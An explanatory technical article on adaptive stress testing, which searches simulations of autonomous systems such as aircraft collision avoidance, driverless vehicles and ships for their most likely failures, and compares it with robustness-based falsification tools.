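# Adaptive stress testing: searching simulations for the most likely failure of an autonomous system

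## Testing a system in simulation when failures are rare

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches a computer simulation for the most likely way for an autonomous system to fail. A learning algorithm controls the random parts of the simulation, such as the wind, sensor errors or a pedestrian's steps, and earns a reward when it causes a failure through a plausible sequence of events. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, introduced the method in 2015 and tested it on ACAS X, a system then under development at the US Federal Aviation Administration that gives pilots instructions when aircraft come too close to each other. Researchers have since applied AST to driverless cars and trucks, neural-network controllers, flight software and ships.

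Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that engineers often begin this kind of testing late, on a mature system whose remaining failures can be extremely rare. Real-world trials are a poor way to find such failures. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) cite an estimate that driverless cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and under some scenarios hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. Most developers therefore test in simulation, where a crash uses only computing time, but rare failures are still rare there.

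### What the simulator contains

A simulator is a program that advances a model of the world in time steps. Its state at any moment is all the values it uses to compute the next state, including positions, speeds and whatever the software inside it holds in memory. The system under test is the controller, planner or other software whose failures the testers want to find. It is often the real product rather than a model of it. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) ran prototypes of ACAS X in their simulator as compiled software whose internal state they could not see. Everything else in the simulator is the environment, including the air or road, the sensors, the other vehicles and the people.

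At each step, the system receives an observation from the environment, such as a measured distance to a pedestrian, and responds with an action, such as braking. The environment then changes in response to that action and to a disturbance, which is any random input at that step. The Stanford AI Lab's introduction to the subject lists sensor noise, the behaviour of other agents and the weather as examples. One disturbance can combine several of these. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a pedestrian-crossing problem in which each disturbance sets both the pedestrian's movement and the errors in the car's sensors. If the starting state, the system and the environment stay fixed, the sequence of disturbances determines everything that happens in a run. A run, represented by its sequence of states and disturbances, is called a path.

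The disturbance model is the probability distribution that assigns a likelihood to each disturbance. Corso and colleagues mention expert knowledge and data as its usual sources. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) used a safety requirement instead in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, which tests the planning software of a commercial driverless truck. They added noise to the truck's estimate of where the nearest vehicle was, and drew that noise from a normal distribution whose spread grows with distance. The spread represents the worst accuracy that the requirement would permit, so a sensor that meets the requirement should cause no larger errors than the model does. Every statement that AST supports about likelihood is relative to the disturbance model. If the model makes it too common for pedestrians to leap into the road, for example, the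 search will return failures caused by leaping pedestrians.

Lee and colleagues assume that the disturbances at different steps are independent, so the likelihood of a whole path is the product of the probability densities of its disturbances. The ratio of two densities shows how much more often values occur near one point than near another, but a density is not a probability, because a continuous quantity has zero probability of taking any exact value.

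A failure event is a set of simulator states that the testers count as failure. For collision avoidance in the air, it is usually a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. Such an event involves both the system and its environment. Corso and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a test vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians. Testers cannot check this by examining the vehicle alone, because a collision also depends on the pedestrian. Similarly, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that failures on a modern ship may emerge from the interaction of subsystems that each work correctly, so tests of single components give only limited evidence about the whole.

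A failure event is not always the system's fault. Lee and colleagues describe an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment and causes a crash that no driver could have avoided. In traffic, and in many other settings, some sequence of disturbances will almost always lead to a failure, so it is more useful to ask how a failure is most likely to happen than whether one is possible.

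### Three gusts of wind

A toy example shows why waiting for failures is slow. Three gusts of wind push a vehicle sideways, one after another. Each gust is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, positive for a push to the right and negative for a push to the left. The vehicle does not correct its course, and it fails if the gusts sum to 6 or more.

Direct Monte Carlo sampling runs the simulator repeatedly with disturbances at their natural frequencies and counts the failures. In this example, a formula gives the expected count in advance. The sum of three independent gusts is also normally distributed, with mean 0, variance 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.73. A sum of 6 is about 3.46 standard deviations above the mean. The chance of reaching it is about 0.000266, so one failure takes about 3,800 runs on average.

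Although a failure occurs on average once in about 3,800 runs, the chance that 3,800 runs contain no failure is about 37 percent, and a tester who wants a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one needs more than 11,000. Measuring the failure rate takes far more runs than seeing one failure. Norden and colleagues derive that estimating a true failure probability p with relative error ε takes roughly (1 − p)/(p × ε²) runs. For the gusts, an error of 10 percent requires about 376,000 runs. Half of those runs end with the vehicle to the left of where it started, nowhere near failure, and the sampler does not use them to choose later runs.

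Wasted runs matter little when each one is only three additions, but a realistic simulator is slow. Warner and colleagues ran 2,000 Monte Carlo simulations of their truck in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in ahead of it, which took a little over 26 hours, or about 47 seconds per run. At that rate, 3,800 runs would take about two days, and 376,000 would take nearly seven months.

Warner and colleagues ran the commercial planner 2,000 times without a collision, and they reasonably took this as a sign of its reliability. In the same study, the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple textbook formula for following traffic, crashed in 40.1 percent of its runs. But a planner that crashed about once in every 670 runs would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 2,000 without a crash. AST found collisions for the commercial planner, using 300 runs in its final evaluation after a longer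 training phase.

Longer simulations are harder to search because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. If there were one gust per step and each gust could take only ten values, three steps would allow 1,000 paths and fifty steps would allow 10⁵⁰. Lee and colleagues write that random sampling can need a very large number of simulations to find a sequence that causes a failure, both because of this growth and because failures are rare.

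### Proof, sampling and search

Testers can look for failures in broadly three ways: formal verification, sampling and falsification. Formal verification, or exhaustive proof, covers every behaviour that a mathematical model of the system allows, so it can establish that the model has no failures. Sampling estimates how often failures occur from the runs that have been carried out, and the estimate becomes more reliable only slowly as runs are added. Falsification searches for any input that makes the system violate its specification. It uses the result of each run to choose the next, usually guided by robustness, a measure of how far the run was from a violation. One failing input is enough to refute a claim of safety, but failing to find one does not prove that the system is safe.

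In the gust example, it is impossible to prove that the vehicle never fails, because a normal distribution has no upper limit and a sum of 6 is always possible. Sampling gives the probability of failure, 0.00027. Falsification might return the gusts 9, 4 and 0, which do cause a failure, but a gust of 9 is so improbable that no one would redesign a vehicle because of it.

Proof gives the strongest result where it is feasible. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) gives an example from a version of ACAS X, in which small neural networks can replace the multi-gigabyte tables that hold the system's decisions. To check that the networks agree with the tables using a verification tool, the method divides the whole input space into boxes along the lines of the tables and examines which instructions the network can produce in each box. Wherever the network and table could disagree, a safety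 net corrects the output. This works because the networks are small and the tables provide an exact specification.

Larger systems seldom offer either advantage. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), a paper on proofs for systems with neural-network controllers, still calls scalability the central obstacle, because current tools do not handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion of practical applications. Norden and colleagues add a difficulty specific to driving. Other road users can cause a crash whatever the car does, so no driving policy is completely safe in every scenario, and complete safety cannot be proved.

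Falsification scales much better, because it needs only the ability to run the simulator. Norden and colleagues argue that because it ignores likelihood, it tends to return exotic scenarios that do not help engineers decide what to fix first. They instead sampled failures by gradually steering the simulations towards dangerous conditions, then corrected the estimated failure rate for that steering. For OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma AI, they estimated one failure per 1,250 miles of simulated highway driving, using about a hundredth of the simulations that standard sampling would need.

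AST searches for failures, as falsification does, and relies on a disturbance model, as sampling does. It is meant for most-likely failure analysis, which Corso and colleagues distinguish from finding any failure and from estimating the total probability of failure. In the toy case, AST would look for the most likely triple of gusts that sums to 6 or more.

### Decisions in sequence

AST treats the choice of disturbances as a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard mathematical model for a series of decisions. An MDP consists of states, actions, a transition rule that gives the next state (or the probabilities of the possible next states) after each action, and rewards, which are numbers attached to the steps. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the process got there.

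The gusts fit this form if someone chooses them instead of leaving them to chance. The state is the distance the vehicle has drifted and the number of gusts still to come. The action is the size of the next gust, which the transition rule adds to the drift. The Markov assumption holds because a vehicle that has drifted 3 units after two gusts has the same possible futures whether the gusts were 1 and 2 or 0 and 3.

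A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. "Always choose a gust of 1" is a policy, but a bad one for causing a failure, since the vehicle ends at 3. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. The sum has to cover the whole run because a strong first gust causes no failure by itself and helps only through where the vehicle is two gusts later.

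Reinforcement learning algorithms look for a good policy by trial and error, without needing the transition rule in advance. The learner tries actions, records the rewards that follow, and shifts towards actions that have led to high returns, while still sometimes trying actions it has rarely taken. In most applications, the learner controls the machine and learns, for example, to drive a car or fly a drone. In AST, the learner controls the disturbances instead, and the car or drone is part of its environment.

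### The idea of adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing lets a learner choose the disturbances at each step of a simulation. The learner receives a reward for reaching a failure event, and a larger one when the disturbances along the way were likely under the disturbance model. Over many runs, it comes to concentrate on failures, and among those, on the ones the model makes most probable. Testers can then replay and examine the path to a failure step by step.

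Koren and colleagues give two reasons for wanting the most likely failure. It shows engineers one way the system can fail, so that they can repair it, and its likelihood is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. The bound applies only to single paths, and many unlikely paths can add up to a considerable risk. In the gust example, 0.00027 is the combined probability of every triple that reaches 6, not the probability of the most likely triple. The bound also holds only if the search has found the most likely failure. Koren and colleagues concede that AST can settle on a local optimum, a failure more likely than its neighbours but not the most likely of all, and that it needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario.

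Adaptive stress testing can work without reading the simulator's state. In the version that Lee and colleagues developed for ACAS X, the learner sets the seeds of the random number generator, which fix the simulator's random draws. It receives the likelihood of each step, a signal that shows whether a failure has occurred, and a measure of how close the run came to one. Norden and colleagues objected in 2019 that approaches that look for the most likely failure need a white-box model, meaning an explicit Markov decision process of the system, which is hard to define for complex software and may behave differently from the real system. This objection does not apply to the earlier ACAS X version.

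## How the search for the most likely failure is set up and solved

Adaptive stress testing poses an optimisation problem with one constraint. The solver, which is the algorithm that chooses the disturbances, looks for the disturbances x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁ that

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁), subject to sₙ ∈ E.

Lee and colleagues set out this objective in their 2018 article. Here sₜ is the state of the simulator at step t, E is the failure event, and p(xₜ | sₜ) is the density that the disturbance model gives to the disturbance xₜ in that state. The density can depend on the state. For example, a pilot who is already turning may be more likely to keep turning. The product is the path likelihood, and the constraint requires the run to end in a failure. Without the constraint, the answer would usually be an ordinary run with no failure.

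The problem has an exact solution for the three gusts of wind, where the vehicle fails if the gusts sum to 6 or more. The natural logarithm of the density of a gust x is −x²/2 − 0.919, so the log density of a whole path is minus half the sum of the squared gusts, minus 2.76. The gusts 2, 2, 2 have the smallest sum of squares of any triple that reaches 6, so they are the most likely failure, with a log density of −8.76. The gusts 1, 2 and 3 also cause a failure, with a log density of −9.76, as does a single gust of 6 with no wind before or after it, at −20.76. The gusts 9, 4 and 0, which a falsification tool might return, have a log density of −51.26, so their density is about 3 × 10¹⁸ times lower than that of 2, 2, 2.

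### From a product to a sum of rewards

In the Markov decision process for AST, the state is the simulator's state and the action is the disturbance. The simulator computes each transition, including the response of the system under test. All the randomness is in the disturbances, so once the solver has chosen one, only one next state is possible. This assumes that the system under test is deterministic or that testers can make it so, as Lipkis and Agogino (2023) state in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*.

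Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, whereas the objective is a product with a condition attached. Lee and colleagues close the gap with a reward in three parts:

- At the end of a run that fails, the solver receives a fixed event reward, which is zero or more.
- At the end of a run that does not fail, it receives the negative of the miss distance, a number that the tester defines to measure how close the run came to a failure.
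- At every earlier step, it receives log p(xₜ | sₜ), the log density of the disturbance it has just chosen.

The step rewards work because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Each gust of 2 has a density of about 0.054. The product of three such densities is 0.000157, and the logarithm of that is −8.76. Adding the three separate logarithms, each −2.92, gives the same number. Since a logarithm increases whenever its argument does, the path with the highest sum is also the path with the highest product. (The article attributes this step to the convexity of the logarithm, which is a slip. The logarithm is concave, and the step needs only that it is increasing.)

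This equivalence holds among failing paths because they all receive the same event reward, so their scores differ only by likelihood. Whether a failing path scores higher than a non-failing path depends on the sizes of the event reward and the miss distance.

The sum matches the product only if every step counts equally. Many reinforcement learning algorithms use a discount factor, which shrinks later rewards. Lee and colleagues set it to 1, so there is no discounting. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, used 0.99 to train a neural network as the solver. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.99 gives the last disturbance about 37 percent of the weight of the first, so unlikely disturbances are penalized less late in a run than early on.

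### The size of the penalty

The gust example shows what happens when the penalty for missing a failure is too small. Let the event reward be 0 and the miss distance be 6 minus the sum of the gusts. The table gives the return of four paths, first with a penalty equal to the miss distance and then with a penalty of three times the miss distance.

| Gusts | Log density | Miss distance | Return, plain miss distance | Return, miss distance × 3 |
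|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −2.76 | 6 | −8.76 | −20.76 |
| 1, 1, 1 | −4.26 | 3 | −7.26 | −13.26 |
| 1.9, 1.9, 1.9 | −8.17 | 0.3 | −8.47 | −9.07 |
| 2, 2, 2 | −8.76 | 0 | −8.76 | −8.76 |

With the plain miss distance, the path 1, 1, 1 has the best return, −7.26, but it is not a failure. A run with no wind scores as well as the most likely failure. More computing time would not help, because even a perfect solver would return the wrong answer.

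The cause is a trade-off between distance and likelihood. Moving the vehicle one unit closer to failure always gains one point, but it also lowers the log density by an amount that grows as the gusts get stronger and exceeds one point once their sum passes 3. If the miss distance has a weight w, the two effects balance at a sum of 3w. A weight above 2 therefore moves the balance point beyond 6, and 2, 2, 2 becomes the best path. An event reward above 1.5 would also fix the problem, with no weight on the distance.

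In the tests of ACAS X, the choice of units scaled the miss distance against the log-probabilities. The miss distance was the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point, evidently in feet, since the average returns in the 2015 paper by Lee and colleagues were between −1,400 and −2,200. Aircraft that avoid a near mid-air collision stay at least 100 feet apart, so every run without a failure lost at least 100 points. By comparison, the first failure the paper describes had a log density of about −40. In nautical miles, the penalty for a 100-foot miss would have been less than 0.02 of a point, and the reward would have done almost nothing to steer the solver toward a failure.

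The same paper began with a reward that avoided this problem by giving 0 for a failure and minus infinity for a run that ended without one, so a path without a failure could never score highest. However, a near miss then scored the same as an uneventful flight. In the gust example, it would take about 3,800 random runs on average to reach the first failure, and every run before it would have the same score. Lee and colleagues observed that their algorithm was largely doing Monte Carlo sampling under this reward, and used the miss distance in all their ACAS X experiments.

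Koren and colleagues (2020) write the end-of-run penalty as −α − βf, where α is a large constant, f is an optional measure of closeness to failure, and β is its weight. They suggest an α of 10,000 and a β of 1,000 for a pole balancing on a cart, and 100,000 and 10,000 for a car at a pedestrian crossing. They list ACAS X with an infinite α and no measure of closeness, which matches the reward as first written but not the one used in the experiments. With α this large, even a very unlikely failure scores better than any run without one, so β affects how quickly the solver finds a failure rather than which path is best.

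The drawback of a large constant is that, until the solver reliably produces failures, the differences in likelihood are very small compared with the differences between hitting and missing. The return of 2, 2, 2 is only one point higher than that of 1, 2, 3, while a miss lowers the return by more than 10,000. Testers without a usable measure of closeness can rely on the constant alone, but the search then needs other techniques to reach its first failure.

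Lipkis and Agogino point out that all of these rewards relax the original problem by replacing the constraint with a penalty. The Stanford AI Lab describes the same choice in terms of a function to minimise. Ideally, the function would measure how far a path is from failure until the path fails, and only its likelihood after that. In practice, a single formula that always combines the two with a weight can be easier to optimise, but this kind of formula went wrong in the gust example.

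Lipkis and Agogino use a different reward, which lets the solver learn from each gust immediately instead of at the end of the run. At each step, the solver receives the log density plus an amount proportional to how much closer the step brought the system to failure, and it receives a bonus on reaching failure. Lipkis and Agogino cite a result that the progress term leaves the best policy unchanged. That holds if the closeness measure ends at the same value in every run, but its final value differs between runs that fail and runs that do not. For the gusts, the progress rewards add up to 6 on the path 2, 2, 2 and to 3 on the path 1, 1, 1. The bonus for failure still has to exceed 1.5.

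### When the solver cannot see the state

A Markov decision process assumes that the solver can read the simulator's state, but in the ACAS X tests, the collision avoidance software kept part of that state in hidden memory. Two moments in an encounter can have the same aircraft positions and speeds and still develop differently. For example, in one of them, the software may have issued an instruction four seconds earlier, and the simulated pilot, who responds after five seconds, is about to follow it. A solver given only positions and speeds could not tell the two moments apart.

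The solver for ACAS X chooses seeds instead of disturbances. At each step, the simulator uses the seed to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model and then advances. The same seed in the same state always produces the same disturbance. Besides providing the signals that the reward needs, the simulator only has to reset itself and report whether the run is over. Lee and colleagues call this kind of simulator a seed-action simulator.

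A list of seeds therefore determines a whole run, and the solver can use the list as a label for the hidden state. To return to a state, it resets the simulator and replays the seeds that led there. Suppose seed 17 produces a first gust of 1.5 and seed 52 then produces a gust of 2.1. The list [17, 52] stands for a vehicle that has drifted 3.6 units with one gust to come, although the solver never receives the gust sizes or the drift.

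The approach is also convenient for engineers because setting the seed of a whole simulator is usually easy. Large simulators often consist of many modules, each with its own memory, and collecting all of that memory into a single state that the solver could read and restore would be a lot of work.

The drawback is that seeds have no meaningful order. Seeds 52 and 53 produce unrelated gusts, so the solver cannot slightly adjust a promising disturbance by changing its seed. It can only try more seeds and record the ones that led to good results.

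### The tree search, step by step

Lee and colleagues search over seeds with Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is the start of the run, each branch is a seed, and each node is the state reached by the seeds on the path to it. Each iteration simulates one complete run. The algorithm follows existing branches, adds one new node, finishes the run with randomly chosen seeds, and then updates the tree.

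At each node it visits, the algorithm first decides whether to try a new seed. There are so many possible seeds that, without a limit, the algorithm could try a new one on every visit and never learn much about any of them. A limit called progressive widening lets it add a new seed only if the number already tried at the node is below k × N^α, where N is the number of visits to the node and k and α are settings (this α is unrelated to the penalty constant above). The algorithm always uses a new seed immediately.

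If the limit does not allow a new seed, the algorithm chooses the existing seed with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N / n).

Q is the average return after using this seed at this node, n is the number of times the algorithm has used the seed there, and c is a setting. The first term is higher for seeds that have led to high returns. The second is an exploration bonus, which is higher for seeds with few trials because their averages are still unreliable.

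The exploration constant c has to fit the scale of the reward. The ACAS X experiments used c = 100. At a node with 2,000 visits, this gives a seed tried once a bonus of about 276 points and a seed tried 20 times a bonus of about 62. The search can therefore retry the first seed even if its average return is up to about 214 points lower than the second's, which is a moderate difference when the reward is based on miss distance in feet. For the gusts, where the returns in the table above differ by less than 20 points, the same setting would make the search try its seeds almost equally often, whatever their results.

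When the chosen seed leads to a state that is not yet in the tree, the expansion step adds a node for it. The algorithm then performs a rollout, completing the run from that state with seeds chosen uniformly at random. Random seeds make the simulator draw disturbances at their natural frequencies, so a rollout is an ordinary Monte Carlo run that starts from an unusual state.

In one possible iteration on the gusts, with a weight of 3 on the miss distance, the algorithm starts at the root and chooses seed 17, which it has tried before and which produces a gust of 1.5. At the next node, the limit allows a new seed, and seed 52 produces a gust of 2.1. This leads to a new state, so the algorithm adds a node and begins a rollout, in which a random seed produces a gust of −0.3. The gusts sum to 3.3, which leaves the vehicle 2.7 short of failure. The log densities sum to −6.13 and the penalty is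 −8.1 (3 × 2.7), so the return is −14.23. The algorithm includes −14.23 in seed 17's average at the root. It includes −12.19 in seed 52's average, because that return excludes the reward for the first gust.

Q averages over many runs, most of which end in random rollouts, so a seed that led to one excellent path and many poor ones can have a low Q. The best path may well occur during a rollout, and the tree does not store rollout steps. The 2018 algorithm therefore separately records the highest return so far and the seeds that produced it, and it returns those seeds at the end. The 2015 paper's procedure was more laborious because it searched for the best first seed, committed to it, and ran a new search for each later step.

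For encounters between two aircraft, both papers used k = 0.5, α = 0.85 and 2,000 iterations, which produce a very wide tree. After 2,000 visits, the limit at the root is 0.5 × 2,000^0.85, or about 320 seeds. Each seed has been visited about six times on average, which is enough to try about two seeds at the second step. An encounter lasts up to 50 steps, so nearly all of the run on a typical branch is a random rollout. The averages still draw the algorithm back to the better branches, and a picture of one tree in the 2015 paper shows a few areas searched much more deeply than the rest.

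With the same width, the search would try about 320 different first gusts, about seven of them 2 or stronger. After two gusts of 2, the vehicle still needs a third at least as strong, and a single rollout has about a 2.3 percent chance of producing one. The search is much better than random sampling, but only at the steps its tree covers.

Each iteration is one run, so the number of simulator steps grows in proportion to the number of iterations. A search with 2,000 iterations of up to 50 steps each takes at most 100,000 simulator steps. In theory, this kind of tree search converges on the best path as the number of iterations grows without limit. If a finite search finds no failure, there may be none that the simulator can reach from that starting point, or the search may have missed one.

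### A neural network as the solver

When Koren and colleagues applied AST to a car at a pedestrian crossing, they compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the disturbances. The network receives the simulator's state and outputs the mean of a normal distribution over disturbances. Its spread is set by separate adjustable parameters that do not depend on the state. At each step, the solver draws a disturbance and passes it directly to the simulator, without using a seed.

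Training alternates between running simulations and adjusting the network. After each batch of runs, the training algorithm estimates how much better or worse each disturbance was than the network's usual choice in the same state, then makes the better ones more likely. The algorithm, trust region policy optimisation, limits how much the network's distribution over disturbances can change in one update, to keep one unusual batch from undoing earlier progress.

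The method now involves two probability distributions. The network's distribution, which changes during training, determines which disturbances the solver tries, while the fixed disturbance model determines the reward. Even if the network learned to produce a gust of 4 in most runs, the log density of that gust under the disturbance model would still be −8.92, and the reward would include that penalty every time.

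In the gust example, the best policy divides the remaining distance equally among the remaining gusts. It starts with a gust of 2, but if the random draw is 3 instead, the best continuation is 1.5 and 1.5. A neural network can learn this as one rule that applies to every drift, including drifts that have not yet come up in training. In the tree, gusts of 1 then 2 lead to a different node from gusts of 2 then 1, even though the vehicle is in the same place, so the search has to learn how to continue from each node separately. Unlike a solver that chooses seeds, the network can also use what it has learned to adjust a gust slightly, such as from 1.8 to 1.9.

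A network of this kind needs the state as input. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) lists this as one of two limitations of the earlier deep learning solver. The other was that testers had to divide the possible starting conditions into a finite set and train a separate solver for each one. A search tree also applies to only one starting point. Lipkis and Agogino draw a new starting state at random for each training run, so that a single network learns to find failures from all of them. However, the network they aim for finds only the most likely failure from each starting state and misses any less likely ones.

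Deep reinforcement learning can also handle hidden state if the network has a memory. Sitorus and colleagues use a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, so its choice of disturbance can depend on all the observations so far in the run. The subsystem models in their ship simulations may come from different suppliers and expose only their inputs and outputs, so a single observation can match several hidden states. Earlier observations help to distinguish them.

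### What a path likelihood measures

A path likelihood is a density, not a probability. The density of 2, 2, 2 is 0.000157 and the probability that the vehicle fails is 0.000266, but they are close only by coincidence, because the density depends on the units. If a tester recorded the gusts in decimetres instead of metres, the most likely failure would be 20, 20, 20 and its density would be a thousand times lower, although the wind would be the same and the vehicle would fail just as often. In units of 100 metres, the density would be about 157, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1.

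Ratios between densities do not have this problem when the paths have the same number of steps and the same kinds of disturbance. The density of 2, 2, 2 is about 2.7 times that of 1, 2, 3 in any unit. Lee and colleagues use likelihoods in this relative sense and call the density an unnormalised measure of how likely an encounter is.

Lipkis and Agogino take a stricter view, arguing that the density of a single failure is not meaningful in either absolute or relative terms because it describes one point and not the region around it. They add that readers can easily mistake a very small value for evidence of exceptionally low risk. For example, one collision might occur only if a pedestrian stops within a particular centimetre, and another if the pedestrian stops anywhere within a particular metre. The first could have twice the density of the second and still be about fifty times rarer. This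 is a good objection to ranking different kinds of failure by their densities, but it matters less for the search, which only needs to compare the densities of two paths.

Lipkis and Agogino also show how to estimate the probability of failure from the path that the search found. They run new simulations with disturbances centred on that path, so that failures become common, and then give each failure a smaller weight to correct for the shift. For the gusts, this would mean drawing each gust around 2 instead of 0. About half of the runs would fail, and a run that ended exactly at 6 would count as about 0.0025 of a failure. The sum of these fractions divided by the total number of runs is an estimate of the true probability.

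They tested a version of this on a simulated small aircraft that lands in gusty wind and fails if it lands too far to either side of the runway's centre line. They could calculate the true probability of failure exactly. It was 4.0 × 10⁻¹³, so direct sampling would need more than a trillion landings on average to see one failure. After 25,000 training runs and 10 million weighted runs, their estimate was 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ (standard deviation 1.4 × 10⁻¹³), which is 19 percent too low. They warn that a search that has not fully converged tends to underestimate the probability of failure, which makes the system look safer than it is.

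Paths with different numbers of steps are harder to compare, because each additional step multiplies the likelihood by another density, and the value of a density depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose the vehicle now fails as soon as its drift reaches 6, even after two gusts. In metres, the most likely failure with two gusts is 3, 3, with a log density of −10.84, and the most likely with three is still 2, 2, 2, at −8.76. Switching to decimetres lowers the log density by 2.30 per gust, to −15.44 for two gusts and −15.66 for three, so the two-gust failure now ranks higher.

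If the disturbance model's densities are below 1, every extra step lowers the return, so the search is biased toward short failures. If the model is narrow enough for typical densities to exceed 1, every ordinary step raises the return, so delaying the failure can increase it. Some studies of driving avoid this by replacing the log density with a penalty for distance from the average disturbance. The penalty is zero for an average step, whatever units the disturbance is measured in.

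The same caution applies to the published ACAS X figures. The 2015 paper reports a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for an encounter that reaches a near mid-air collision after 36 seconds, and 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ for one that reaches it after 48 seconds. The second density is about twelve times higher, but if each path stops at its collision, as the method prescribes, it is also a product over twelve more steps, so the comparison does not show which encounter is more common.

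Comparing paths over the same number of steps solves this problem. When Lipkis and Agogino combine several failures in one estimate, they extend the shorter ones with randomly drawn disturbances. In the gust example, the most likely third gust after 3, 3 is 0. The log density of the extended path in metres is −11.76, which is three below that of 2, 2, 2, and the gap is the same in decimetres.

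## Most likely failure versus worst failure

Adaptive stress testing ranks failures by path likelihood. Most falsification tools instead rank runs by robustness, a signed measure of how much a run satisfies or violates a requirement. The run that violates a requirement by the widest margin can be very different from the most likely failure.

### Robustness and falsification

To calculate robustness, testers first write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold over a period of time. A common test problem for falsification tools is a model of a car's automatic transmission, with throttle and brake as its inputs. One requirement is "always, from 0 to 30 seconds, speed < 120". At each moment, the margin is 120 minus the speed. "Always" takes the minimum over time, so the robustness of a run is its smallest margin over the 30 seconds. A run with a top speed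 of 112 has a robustness of 8, and one with a top speed of 131 has a robustness of −11. A run satisfies the requirement if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative.

Fainekos and Pappas introduced this measure in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009), and Donzé and Maler restated it as a short set of rules in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010). "Eventually" takes the largest margin over the period, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. The rules reduce a long requirement to a single number. If a run's robustness is 8, its speed could have differed by anything less than 8 at every moment, and the run would still satisfy the requirement.

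A pass or fail result gives a search little guidance. If the speed limit is 120, runs with top speeds of 60 and 115 both pass, but the first has a robustness of 60 and the second has 5, so the second is a better place to look for a violation. Falsification therefore searches for inputs that minimize robustness, and any input that makes it negative is a failure. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) still describes this as the common way to pose the problem.

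*S-TaLiRo* (Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, 2011) is a widely used tool of this kind. The user supplies a simulation model, a requirement, a range of starting conditions and a range for each input. The tool proposes an input, runs the simulation, calculates the robustness and uses it to choose the next input. If it runs out of time without finding a violation, it returns the run with the lowest robustness. In one demonstration, four heaters warmed ten rooms that started at between 17 and 18 degrees, and each room had its own minimum temperature. The tool found a run with a robustness of −0.429, in which at least one room became too cold. The user had specified that an outside input lay between 1 and 2, but not which values in that range were common.

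### Similar algorithms with a different objective

Some falsification tools use the same kinds of algorithm as AST. Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to choose the throttle and brake as the simulation ran. After each step, the network received a reward of e^(−ρ) − 1, where ρ is the robustness at that moment. This reward has no term for likelihood, so a network would learn to push the vehicle as far as it could. If the requirement is that the three gusts sum to less than 6, the last step of 2, 2, 2 earns a reward of 0 and the last step of 3, 3, 3 earns about 19.

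Akazaki and colleagues gave each method 20 attempts, of up to 200 simulations each, to break each of nine requirements for the transmission. On a simple speed limit, one of their two learning algorithms succeeded in all 20 attempts, while two standard optimisation methods, simulated annealing and cross-entropy, never succeeded. On two other requirements, the same learning algorithm succeeded in 5 and 10 percent of attempts, against 85 percent for cross-entropy. Akazaki and colleagues explain that this algorithm tends to choose extreme inputs, which do not break those two requirements.

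The tree search in *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (Ernst, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) mostly begins with inputs at the ends of their ranges, held for long stretches, and gradually turns to finer values if those cause no failure. It broke the 120 speed limit in all 50 trials and needed only 8.5 simulations on average, because full throttle with no braking is one of the first inputs it tries. CMA-ES, a strong general-purpose optimiser, needed 39.7. Even random sampling succeeded in 43 of the 50 trials, usually within a few hundred simulations, so this failure is not rare when every throttle setting is equally likely. It would be much rarer under a disturbance model of how people drive, because few drivers hold the throttle fully open for half a minute.

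Zhang, Ernst and colleagues (2018), in *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search*, come even closer to the method that Lee and colleagues used for ACAS X. Both use Monte Carlo tree search with progressive widening and the same exponent of 0.85. However, each branch of Zhang and Ernst's tree stands for a region of input values instead of a seed, and its score is the lowest robustness found below it instead of an average return. A hill-climbing optimiser, which makes repeated small improvements, replaces the random rollout that completes each run.

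One of Zhang and colleagues' test requirements shows why a tree can help. The speed must either stay below 100 for the first 29 seconds or stay above 65 in the last second, so a violation needs a fast start and hard braking at the end. At a steady speed of 82.5, both margins are 17.5. Driving faster at the start reduces only the first margin, and braking at the end reduces only the second. The robustness of an "or" requirement is the larger of the two margins, so neither change alone lowers it. On this requirement and one other, hill climbing alone succeeded in at most 30 to 40 percent of trials, and they report that their tree search succeeded much more often.

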